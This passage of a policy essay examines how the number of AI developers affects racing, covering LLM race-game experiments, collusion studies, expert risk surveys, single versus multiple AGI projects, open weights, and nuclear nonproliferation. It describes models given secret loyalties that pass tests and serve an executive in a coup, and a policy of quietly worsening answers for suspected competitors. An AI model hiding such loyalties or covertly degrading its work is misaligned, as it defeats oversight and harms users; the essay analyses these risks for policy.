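Pham and colleagues, who include both Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the race with language models as the players. In the first five rounds of two-company races, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time. Humans chose it 56% of the time, close to the 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, another small OpenAI model.

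This similarity is misleading because a language model can match the human average without reacting to rivals as people do. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a human player's next move, with 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model, but it had only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two small OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of companies:

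| Companies in the race | Unsafe moves by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves by GPT-5.4-nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

In separate two-company races, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe only 50% to 58% of the time, depending on the risk condition. Comparing these with the larger races does not establish that a third company made the model much more reckless, because the researchers did not match the two sets of races and adding a company also changes the payoffs. If everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 point per round with two companies and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. Sharing the prize equally gives each company 50 points in a two-company race but 20 in a five-company race, so winning it alone is worth 50 extra points in the first case and 80 in the second. The instructions also get longer as companies are added.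 Any of these changes could alter a model's behaviour, and with only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, some of the variation may be chance.

The models may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which did not play in the larger races. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. More capable models may do better.

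Small changes in wording had much larger effects than the number of companies. When the researchers described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Anyone simulating an AI race with language models could therefore get almost any level of recklessness by changing the description of the players. The results are evidence about how these models behave under particular instructions, but a poor guide to how companies would respond to another competitor.

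### How many rivals can hold back

Economists have studied the effect of group size much more thoroughly, in experiments on collusion between firms. Firms in the same market can raise their joint profits by limiting how much they produce, but each can earn more by producing more than its share. AI developers who would all be better off going slowly have the same problem. Unlike the firms' customers, who want collusion to fail, the public has an interest in the developers' restraint succeeding.

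In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. Pairs showed some collusion. Groups of three tended to produce as much as theory predicts for firms that each act in their own interest. Groups of four or five never colluded, and typically produced at least that much. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined the results of many such studies with two new experiments involving 368 people. They found that collusion fell from two firms to three, and again from three to four.

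To test whether larger groups just need more time to learn to cooperate, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds. Pairs became collusive, but no group of four did so permanently.

On this evidence, moderate restriction would do little to help AI developers slow down together. Cutting the number of frontier developers from ten to five would not be enough, because groups of five never held back in Huck and colleagues' experiments. The number would probably have to fall to two or three, and concentration of power is a much greater worry with so few developers.

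### Number or incentives

Small groups may cooperate more because there are fewer people to coordinate, or because each member has less to gain by not cooperating. Which explanation is right matters for policy, because a government can change incentives without reducing the number of members.

In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022) tried to separate the two explanations. They measured the incentive to collude as a firm's gain from collusion divided by the extra profit it could make by cheating. In their version of the standard game, this ratio is 0.89 with two firms and 0.64 with four, so collusion is less attractive in the larger group. They then designed a second game that keeps the ratio at 0.64 for two, three and four firms and removes round numbers that might draw players to a particular choice.

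In the standard game, smaller groups colluded more, as in earlier studies. In the redesigned game, group size had no effect on average output or profit, but choices varied more in smaller groups, with more collusive ones and more very competitive ones. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite a similar result from Isaac and Walker's 1988 study of contributions to a shared fund. People contributed less in groups of ten than in groups of four, but the difference disappeared when each contribution brought every member the same return in both group sizes.

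*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) reports a more recent experiment in which cooperation fell as groups grew, even though the main payoffs stayed the same. People played in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Whatever the group's size, everyone earned 14 points if all cooperated and 10 if nobody did. The payoffs for being the only one to cooperate, or the only one not to, also stayed fixed. Players could change their choice at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average.

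Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to uncertainty about what the other players will do. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the others is 80% likely to start by cooperating, independently of the rest. The chance that they all do so is 80% in a pair, 41% in a group of five and 17% in a group of nine. A player who expects someone to defect has less reason to cooperate, even if everyone would prefer full cooperation.

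In some games, players could choose any level of cooperation instead of all or nothing. This greatly reduced cooperation, even though it could have let players build trust in small steps. AI developers face this kind of choice because they can trim a test or shorten a review without abandoning safety altogether. A clear rule that a developer either follows or breaks may therefore be easier to sustain than a general promise to be careful.

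The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right. Hanaki and Masiliūnas's groups had at most four members and played a fixed 20 rounds, while Martínez-Martínez and Normann's had up to nine and never knew when the game would end. Larger groups also don't always cooperate less. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite work by Nosenzo and colleagues on contributions to a shared fund, in which groups of eight cooperated more than groups of four when each contribution returned little to each member, and less when it returned a lot.

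An extra competitor in a real AI race would probably change both the incentives and the uncertainty, so the standard experiments may be the better guide to what happens when a company enters or leaves. But if incentives explain much of the effect, a government could get some of the same restraint by making it less profitable to be first.

Communication also helps rivals cooperate. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared markets with and without communication and found that talking raised profits whatever the number of firms. Regular meetings between AI developers might therefore offset some of the difficulty of getting many of them to cooperate, though these would raise antitrust concerns.

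None of these experiments tests the unilateralist's curse, because their players are rivals who know what each outcome is worth to them. A test would have to give people a shared interest and separate, imperfect clues about whether an action was good or bad, then vary how many of them could take that action alone.

### What experts expect

Laboratory games for small sums can't reproduce a dictatorship or an attack that kills millions, so the evidence on such outcomes includes expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

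The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that both would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for four of the risks.

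| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The choice between openness and restriction involves weighing the risk of dangerous capabilities against the risk of centralised power, and the experts did not clearly rate one above the other. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for centralisation. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included centralisation and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. However, the survey's definition of centralisation also covered an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking more of inequality than of a seizure of power.

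The experts expected safeguards to reduce the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from centralised power by only about two fifths. Centralisation fell less even though it started with a higher probability and so, as Saeri and colleagues warn, had more room to fall. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are also well placed to keep its benefits. If the experts are right, a policy that reduces racing by concentrating power would replace one problem with another that is harder to manage. But the survey did not specify the safeguards, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a few voluntary standards.

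The probabilities are probably too high. The experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with safeguards. Forecasting tournaments have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by that year at 0.01% to 0.35%, although at least one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some participants had also volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, which makes comparisons between risks more useful than the absolute numbers.

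The experts agreed more about who should act. On a scale from 1 to 5, they typically rated the responsibility of developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies at 4 or 5. Users and the wider public, whom they considered the most vulnerable, typically got a 2 or 3. Companies that supply computing power or data also got fairly low ratings, although chip controls work by restricting what such companies can buy or sell.

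Putting responsibility on developers is compatible with either strategy. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, so someone who wanted a single national project and someone who wanted audits for dozens of companies could have given the same answers.

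## The arguments over centralisation and open weights

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated dangerous capabilities and centralised power as similarly likely to cause a catastrophe, so a government can't use their ratings to decide which risk to accept more of. Researchers and companies have argued about this choice by asking how many projects should build frontier AI and who should be able to run the finished models. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because a government could merge all frontier development into one project and then publish its models' weights, or let ten companies compete and forbid them all from publishing theirs.

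### One Western project or several

Forethought, a research nonprofit that sells no AI products, has compared having one Western AGI project with having several. Centralising could mean merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. Since almost all the Western projects are American, the US government would decide whether to centralise.

A single project would have no Western rivals to race against, though teams inside it might still compete. Forethought expects this benefit to be modest, because a government could regulate several projects instead. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

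Centralisation could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling all the West's chips might lengthen it and give the US time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a larger bureaucracy might slow the US down. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target and might face serious attacks earlier. A national project with 1,000 staff could have more weak points than three companies with 100 staff each. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop theft by weaker groups than by China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

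Centralisation would more clearly increase the concentration of power. A lone project would have no rival with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best models to itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, because a president has more time for one project than for each of six.

Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be bad overall because of this concentration, but it is more confident that nobody should be sure centralising would be good. Its analysis assumes that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) is below 10%, and that the government could secure several projects well enough. Someone who rejected either assumption could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour merging the projects.

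It also argues that the design of the projects matters more than their number. For example, a single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with many companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Critics reply that such a body would itself be a form of centralisation. However, it could only refuse permission, whereas a single project would have the technology itself.

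### The case for a single project

Critics of this analysis argue that if a single misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe, the world should have as few projects as possible, because each one might build such an AI. Forethought replies that each new project is also another chance to build a safe AI, and that one safe AI might protect everyone from the unsafe ones. The table shows how much depends on which side is right, using an illustrative 10% chance that each project independently builds a misaligned AI.

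| Assumption | Risk with one project | Risk with three projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 27.1% |
| One aligned AI is enough to prevent it | 10% | 0.1% |

Real projects would not fail independently, which would shrink both differences.

The critics think the first row is closer to the truth because destroying is easier than protecting. People are easy to kill or threaten, and a defender may have to stop every attack. The authors answer that a single responsible company could change what the others do. It could publish strong evidence that normal training methods produce misaligned AI, or show that a safe method is also profitable. One author guessed that the second row would fit better for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending civilisation.

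The critics doubt that companies would share a solution, because that would give valuable secrets to competitors. They also point out that customers kept switching to more capable models even when they knew the models lied. The author who had made the guess agreed that this was discouraging and had become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. The experiments on collusion suggest similar numbers, because restraint mostly broke down in groups larger than two or three.

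A single project would also be easier to pause, because researchers who saw a warning sign could investigate it without losing ground to a Western rival. Some critics add that bureaucracy would slow the project down, which they see as an advantage because it would leave more time for safety research. This argument is weaker if the project exists to beat China.

Finally, a hacker needs to succeed against only one project. Suppose a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, the hacker has to divide its effort and has only a 33% chance against each, but the chance that at least one theft succeeds is about 70%. The authors reply that each project's security only has to be good enough, and they expect that the US government could protect two to five projects against most state attackers. If they are wrong, the case for merging becomes much stronger.

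Some supporters of a single project think one is inevitable, because training costs keep rising and the leader may pull far ahead once AI automates AI research. Forethought answers that rising costs make it harder to sustain many projects, but don't necessarily leave only one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. A government could also limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

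### How a small group could seize power

Coups have always needed many soldiers to follow the plotters' orders and many officials to keep the state running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove this safeguard.

The most direct way for a leader to concentrate power is to replace the people they depend on. A head of state or a general could hand over the work of soldiers and officials to AI systems, justifying each step by lower costs or faster decisions. If the systems obey whoever is at the top, that person eventually needs nobody else's cooperation.

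An executive with enough control over training could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in every test but serves the executive when it matters. The model might then help to train its successors and pass the loyalty on. Once the armed forces depended on these models, the executive could use the models to seize power.

The remaining way is exclusive access. If AI automates AI research, a company's internal models could become far better than anything available outside it. A few executives or officials could use them to plan strategy, hack their opponents, design weapons and persuade the public, while nobody else had comparable help. This advantage could make up for an initial lack of soldiers or official authority.

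These methods can be combined. For example, a company's leaders might use exclusive access to win military contracts and then supply robots that are secretly loyal to those leaders.

Rival projects could interfere at several points. Their staff would know how to look for a hidden loyalty and would benefit from exposing one. Competition would also push each company to sell its best models, which would give courts, other parts of government and journalists similar tools. Governments need rival suppliers to follow Davidson and colleagues' recommendation that they buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, so that no one company's model controls everything.

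Rivals are an imperfect safeguard, however. They usually see only the models that a company releases, and ordinary testing would miss a well-hidden loyalty. Fierce competition could also give an executive an excuse to skip internal checks. Having several suppliers would not stop a president if all their models obeyed the president's orders. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want developers to audit models for secret loyalties, and to enforce rules about what anyone, including their own leaders, may ask a model to do. These measures are useful with one project or many, but the leaders of a single project could drop them more easily.

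### Sharing control of a single project

An international project would have the advantages of a single developer without giving control to one country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could gain such a large advantage that it would in effect govern the world. If this is a serious possibility, it argues, several democratic governments should control the project together, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

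Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a design modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 computing operations.

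The US would have 52% of the votes, the other founders 15% between them, and the rest of the world up to 33%. The US could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which principles to train it to follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The US and all the other founders together would have 67%, just over two thirds, so the US would need broad support to make the AI loyal to the US. But the other members couldn't make a major decision without the US.

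Physical controls would back up the voting rules. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the US, the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted model weights. The proposal's author admits that the US might not accept such a shutdown power, and has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

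In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes sharing control through the stock market instead. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares. Bostrom thinks that existing property law may be more reliable than a new organisation for AGI, and that foreign powers with a stake in the project would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The industry already resembles this model, so governments could adopt it quickly.

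Bostrom argues that shareholding would also be fairer than a US government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. The Gini index runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything). The US project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal say, while global share ownership would score perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

This comparison is better evidence about the distribution of profits than of power. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others 1,000. If the founders held 0.1% of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and every other share had one vote, the founders could outvote everyone else combined. Bostrom says the numbers are illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely too, but a company's founders would have a strong incentive to resist sharing control.

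The two proposals differ over whom to trust. *AGI and World Government* warns that a private company's AI would probably obey its chief executive or board, and that company law wasn't designed to restrain political power. Bostrom replies that a national project might not remain democratic either. Even Vice-President Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project until he became president. Bostrom's plan relies on the US government keeping its promise not to seize the company, a promise it would be most tempted to break when AGI was most valuable. The international project would at least give other countries a way to shut it down, although the US would have to agree to it first.

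Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Competition would limit each company's profits and power, but a company that held back a harmful product might lose the business to another.

### The dispute over openness begins

Even if only a few companies build frontier AI models, many people may be able to run them. In 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that these models pose three problems for regulators. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after deployment, and capabilities spread quickly, especially through open release or theft. They proposed safety standards, a duity to register and report on frontier models, and enforcement powers that might include licensing. The paper's authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could afford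 a licence more easily than small competitors could.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the free AI course fast.ai, replied the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than they can for a computer or a pen, because its effects depend on how people use it. He therefore wanted regulators to control harmful uses instead of development. He warned that licensing development would leave full access to a few companies, while everyone else got only the products those companies chose to sell. He expected the most power-hungry people to then try to take over or steal from these companies, with fewer people able to defend society.

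Howard's distinction between development and use works well for hiring software or medical devices, where a regulator can find the user. It works less well when a terrorist uses a downloaded model in private, since the first sign of misuse may be the attack.

### Nonproliferation and the adaptation buffer

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for restricting access on national security grounds. They say society should spread a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it lets attackers cause a catastrophe. They put AI that can help make biological weapons or attack power grids and water systems in the second group, because both kinds of attack are hard to defend against. A virus spreads before anyone can develop a cure. Infrastructure often runs on old software that its operators can't easily update, and an attacker needs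 to find only one hole.

Their nonproliferation policy aims to stop catastrophic capabilities from spreading to terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their model weights, and technical safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks. The authors don't want a single government project to monopolise AI, because they think rivals might attack it before it succeeded.

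Schmidt, a former head of Google, invests in technology companies. Wang was then running Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and has worked for the US military. Both had business interests in how governments treat AI, though a strict limit on who may run models could also have lost them customers.

Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that AI could soon help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, but disagrees about the remedy. A policy can target the frontier, which gets more expensive to reach, or a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper once someone has reached it. Stopping terrorists requires the second kind of policy, because the ability to help a novice make smallpox is just as dangerous when it is no longer at the frontier.

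Suppose only a huge data centre can run such a model at first. A government can watch a few data centres. A couple of years later, an equally capable model may run on a good gaming computer, and the government would have to watch millions of homes. Toner concludes that permanent nonproliferation would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. In that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Power grid operators could update their security, and software companies could use the newest models to find and fix weaknesses. Health authorities could stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner presents these as examples, not expert advice.

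One way to lengthen the buffer is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. The other is to delay wide access, and Toner supports limited restriction. Companies already keep their best models private for months or years before equally good open ones appear, a delay Toner considers valuable.

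### When attack is much easier than defence

An adaptation buffer is useful only if it lasts long enough to build defences. Suppose a dangerous capability reaches open models two years after it appears at the frontier, and defences take five years to build. Forecasting the capability a year before it appears and delaying its spread by two more years would give defenders exactly the five years they need. If defences took ten years, or if no adequate defence existed, attackers would still get the capability first.

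Biology may be such a case, but the defences need not be designed for each new virus. Masks work against viruses that nobody has seen before, and companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening is also a restriction, but on materials instead of models. It may last longer than control over weights if making DNA remains harder than copying a file.

Engineers can often fix a weakness in a power grid or water system once they know about it, but the operator may be unable to install the fix for years. Toner concedes that such work could be too slow, or that someone could suddenly find a way to make widely available models much better at hacking. Some argue that defenders will always have newer models than terrorists do. Toner thinks this will help in some cases, but it doesn't help a water company that can't replace its old software.

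If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that defence lags far behind, and Toner is right that capabilities spread anyway, neither approach prevents the attack. Restriction would still have some value, because each year of delay is a year without the attack and another year to look for a defence. Toner's argument counts against relying on permanent control, but it doesn't show that a short delay is best.

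Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if AI improves so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. The argument also doesn't cover loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Toner finds some of the restrictions promising for risks that come from the frontier. Chip export controls, for example, could reduce the number of actors able to build the largest data centres, though they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

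The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation actually want to delay open releases by a year or two, and are at least as worried about AI taking over as about terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about both, and think humans could lose control if even one person released a capable AI agent without safeguards. If that is true, open weights are dangerous even without terrorists, and Toner's case for adaptation doesn't address that danger.

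### The July 2026 letter

The dispute became a public fight between companies in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely.

News reports gave different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing. AI News (2026) counted two dozen on the first day. Park (2026), in *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show*, reported at least 25, without OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI was on an expanded list a few days later, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 as of 3 August. Microsoft's page lists Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX,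 among others, but not Anthropic.

The letter admits that publishing weights carries risks, but argues that openness makes AI safer. Defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find weaknesses and practise responses, and outside researchers can examine an open model and improve its safeguards. Closed models can also be stolen or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few of them, each one becomes a single point of failure.

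Open weights avoid single points of failure only if companies don't all build on the same open model. The letter's argument that openness helps defenders also depends on whether they can act on what they learn, which is much easier with a web browser that updates itself than with a water pump.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would not stop terrorists, who probably would not be working through legitimate US businesses. It also would not address his main worry, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous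 model in secret and give it only to its army.

Amodei instead supported keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping large-scale distillation of US models, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work fully, and Amodei thinks even China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons.

Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. The letter calls distillation a normal technique and proposes narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying, which Amodei also supports. He disagrees with the letter about whether openness favours defence. He fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while defending against it would take years even at the speed of the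 US programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions, but tests can answer them only in part. They can measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, but whether openness favours attack or defence depends just as much on how fast a country could make and distribute a vaccine, which tests can't measure. If a model that fails the tests can't be released, mandatory testing is a form of licensing, and could amount to a ban on some open models.

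### Commercial interests and a public alternative

Each side's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips, and The State of AI points out that thousands of companies running their own models would buy more chips than five companies selling access to models. Microsoft sells access to closed models and hosts open ones. Many smaller signatories build products on open models and would pay more without them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and both a crackdown on distillation and limits on China's chips would hold back its competitors. Amodei denies that the goal is to protect the company from competition.

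These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't show who is right. Self-interest alone doesn't explain OpenAI's signature as easily, since it mainly sells closed models, though a company gives up little by signing a popular letter. It is also possible to support open weights and want AI development to slow down. Willison reports that on 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei, asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

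In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski acknowledges the dangers of misuse but objects to private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. The essay's main example is a policy that let Anthropic quietly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make.

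Konwinski proposes a research commons with enough public, charitable and company money to give independent scientists access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power. More people could then find flaws, and developers would not necessarily have to publish every model's weights. Accidents and theft could also happen at the commons, so it would need the same security as a company with similar models. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, both of which signed the July letter.

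### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, share Toner's emphasis on preparing for harm. They call AI a transformative technology but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's capabilities, which would limit how fast AI transforms society. They want many kinds of defence against AI's risks and consider society's resilience the most neglected of these. Their essay announces a nonprofit that will study these subjects, so they have a professional interest in the approach but no obvious commercial interest.

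*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. On this view, society has time to adapt and need not decide in advance exactly which actors to trust. Better hospitals and more secure power grids protect people whether the harm comes from a terrorist, a careless company or an AI system that has escaped control.

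However, slow institutions can also be slow to defend themselves. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt useful AI, it may take as long to fix its computer security, while a small criminal group can start using a new model the day it appears. Slow adoption therefore protects people better from harms that require large organisations to change, such as handing the army over to AI, than from attacks by a few individuals. Resilience against a seizure of power depends on courts, armed forces and rival companies that can still refuse orders or expose wrongdoing, rather than on vaccines and software updates.

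### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how bad a dictatorship would be compared with a pandemic. Many depend on facts that people could in principle establish:

- **How well defenders can keep up.** Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a lasting advantage in biology and infrastructure, while the signatories of the July letter think wide access helps defenders. The answer probably differs between web browsers, water systems and viruses.
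- **How long restriction delays a capability.** Toner expects a couple of years between the frontier and cheap hardware. A much longer delay would make nonproliferation more useful, and a much shorter one would leave little time to prepare.
- **How far ahead the leading project can get.** If the leader can outgrow everyone else within months, rivals won't be able to restrain it, and who controls the project matters more than how many others there are. Kapoor and colleagues expect society to change more slowly than that.
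- **Whether a government can secure and regulate several projects.** Forethought thinks the US could do both. Its critics expect the weakest project to leak its weights and competition to wear down the rules.
- **How China would respond.** A merger of US projects could lead China to speed up, or could give the US a large enough lead to slow down. Amodei's plan for global testing also depends on China's cooperation.
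- **Whether limits on a single project would last.** Shutdown powers, voting rules and promises to shareholders all have to survive after the project becomes powerful enough to ignore them. Nobody can test this safely in advance.

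## What nuclear nonproliferation achieved

Toner expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread from the frontier to cheap hardware within a couple of years. Nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly. More than eighty years after the first atomic bomb, nine countries have them: the US, Russia, the UK, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The small number looks like a success for governments, which have worked hard at nonproliferation, though it is harder to establish how much their policies did to keep it small.

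### The spread that didn't happen

At a news conference in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there would be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

The gap between 25 and nine exaggerates what policy achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty and describing what might happen if the talks failed. Earlier that year, the US Defense Department had predicted eight more nuclear powers, for a total of twelve, partly because it thought cost and a lack of military need might deter other countries. That forecast was only three higher than today's total.

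Counting attempts is more informative. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 had launched one and ten had acquired usable weapons. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its bombs. These counts are uncertain because governments hide such programmes, and another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 launches. With either figure, about four in ten of the countries that launched a programme never got a weapon. According to Dalton (2026), Italy and Sweden are among the US partners that considered building a bomb and then dropped the idea.

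In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (2024), the political scientist Nicholas Miller calculates that a new nuclear power has appeared every seven years on average. He thinks this slow pace has made each one easier for the rest of the world to manage.

### Controlling material, trade and motives

A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and making this fissile material is usually the hardest part of building one. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235, while bombs typically need about 90%, which takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors but must then be separated from intensely radioactive spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects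 nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

IAEA inspectors check that no nuclear material goes missing. They compare a country's records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. These checks, called safeguards, are meant to reveal a diversion early enough for other governments to react. At first the inspectors looked mainly at sites that countries had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme alongside its declared one. Since 1997, countries have been able to sign an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

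Exporters of nuclear technology also limit what they sell. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for selling reactors, enrichment equipment and related goods.

Other measures make countries less interested in having a bomb. Bell (2023) lists tools the US has used on allies and adversaries, including defence commitments, troops and arms abroad, economic sanctions and civilian nuclear cooperation. An ally under US protection has less need for its own weapons and more to lose if it builds them. In their introduction to a set of statistical studies, Gartzke and Kroenig report that Bleek and Lorber found evidence that nuclear security guarantees reduce the incentive to build weapons.

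The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned much of this into a bargain. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Under Article VI, every member also promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The Loop's *Nuclear future* points out that extensive monitoring covers the promise not to acquire weapons. The disarmament promise has no deadline and no comparable inspections, so the bargain has been much better enforced against countries without weapons than against those with them.

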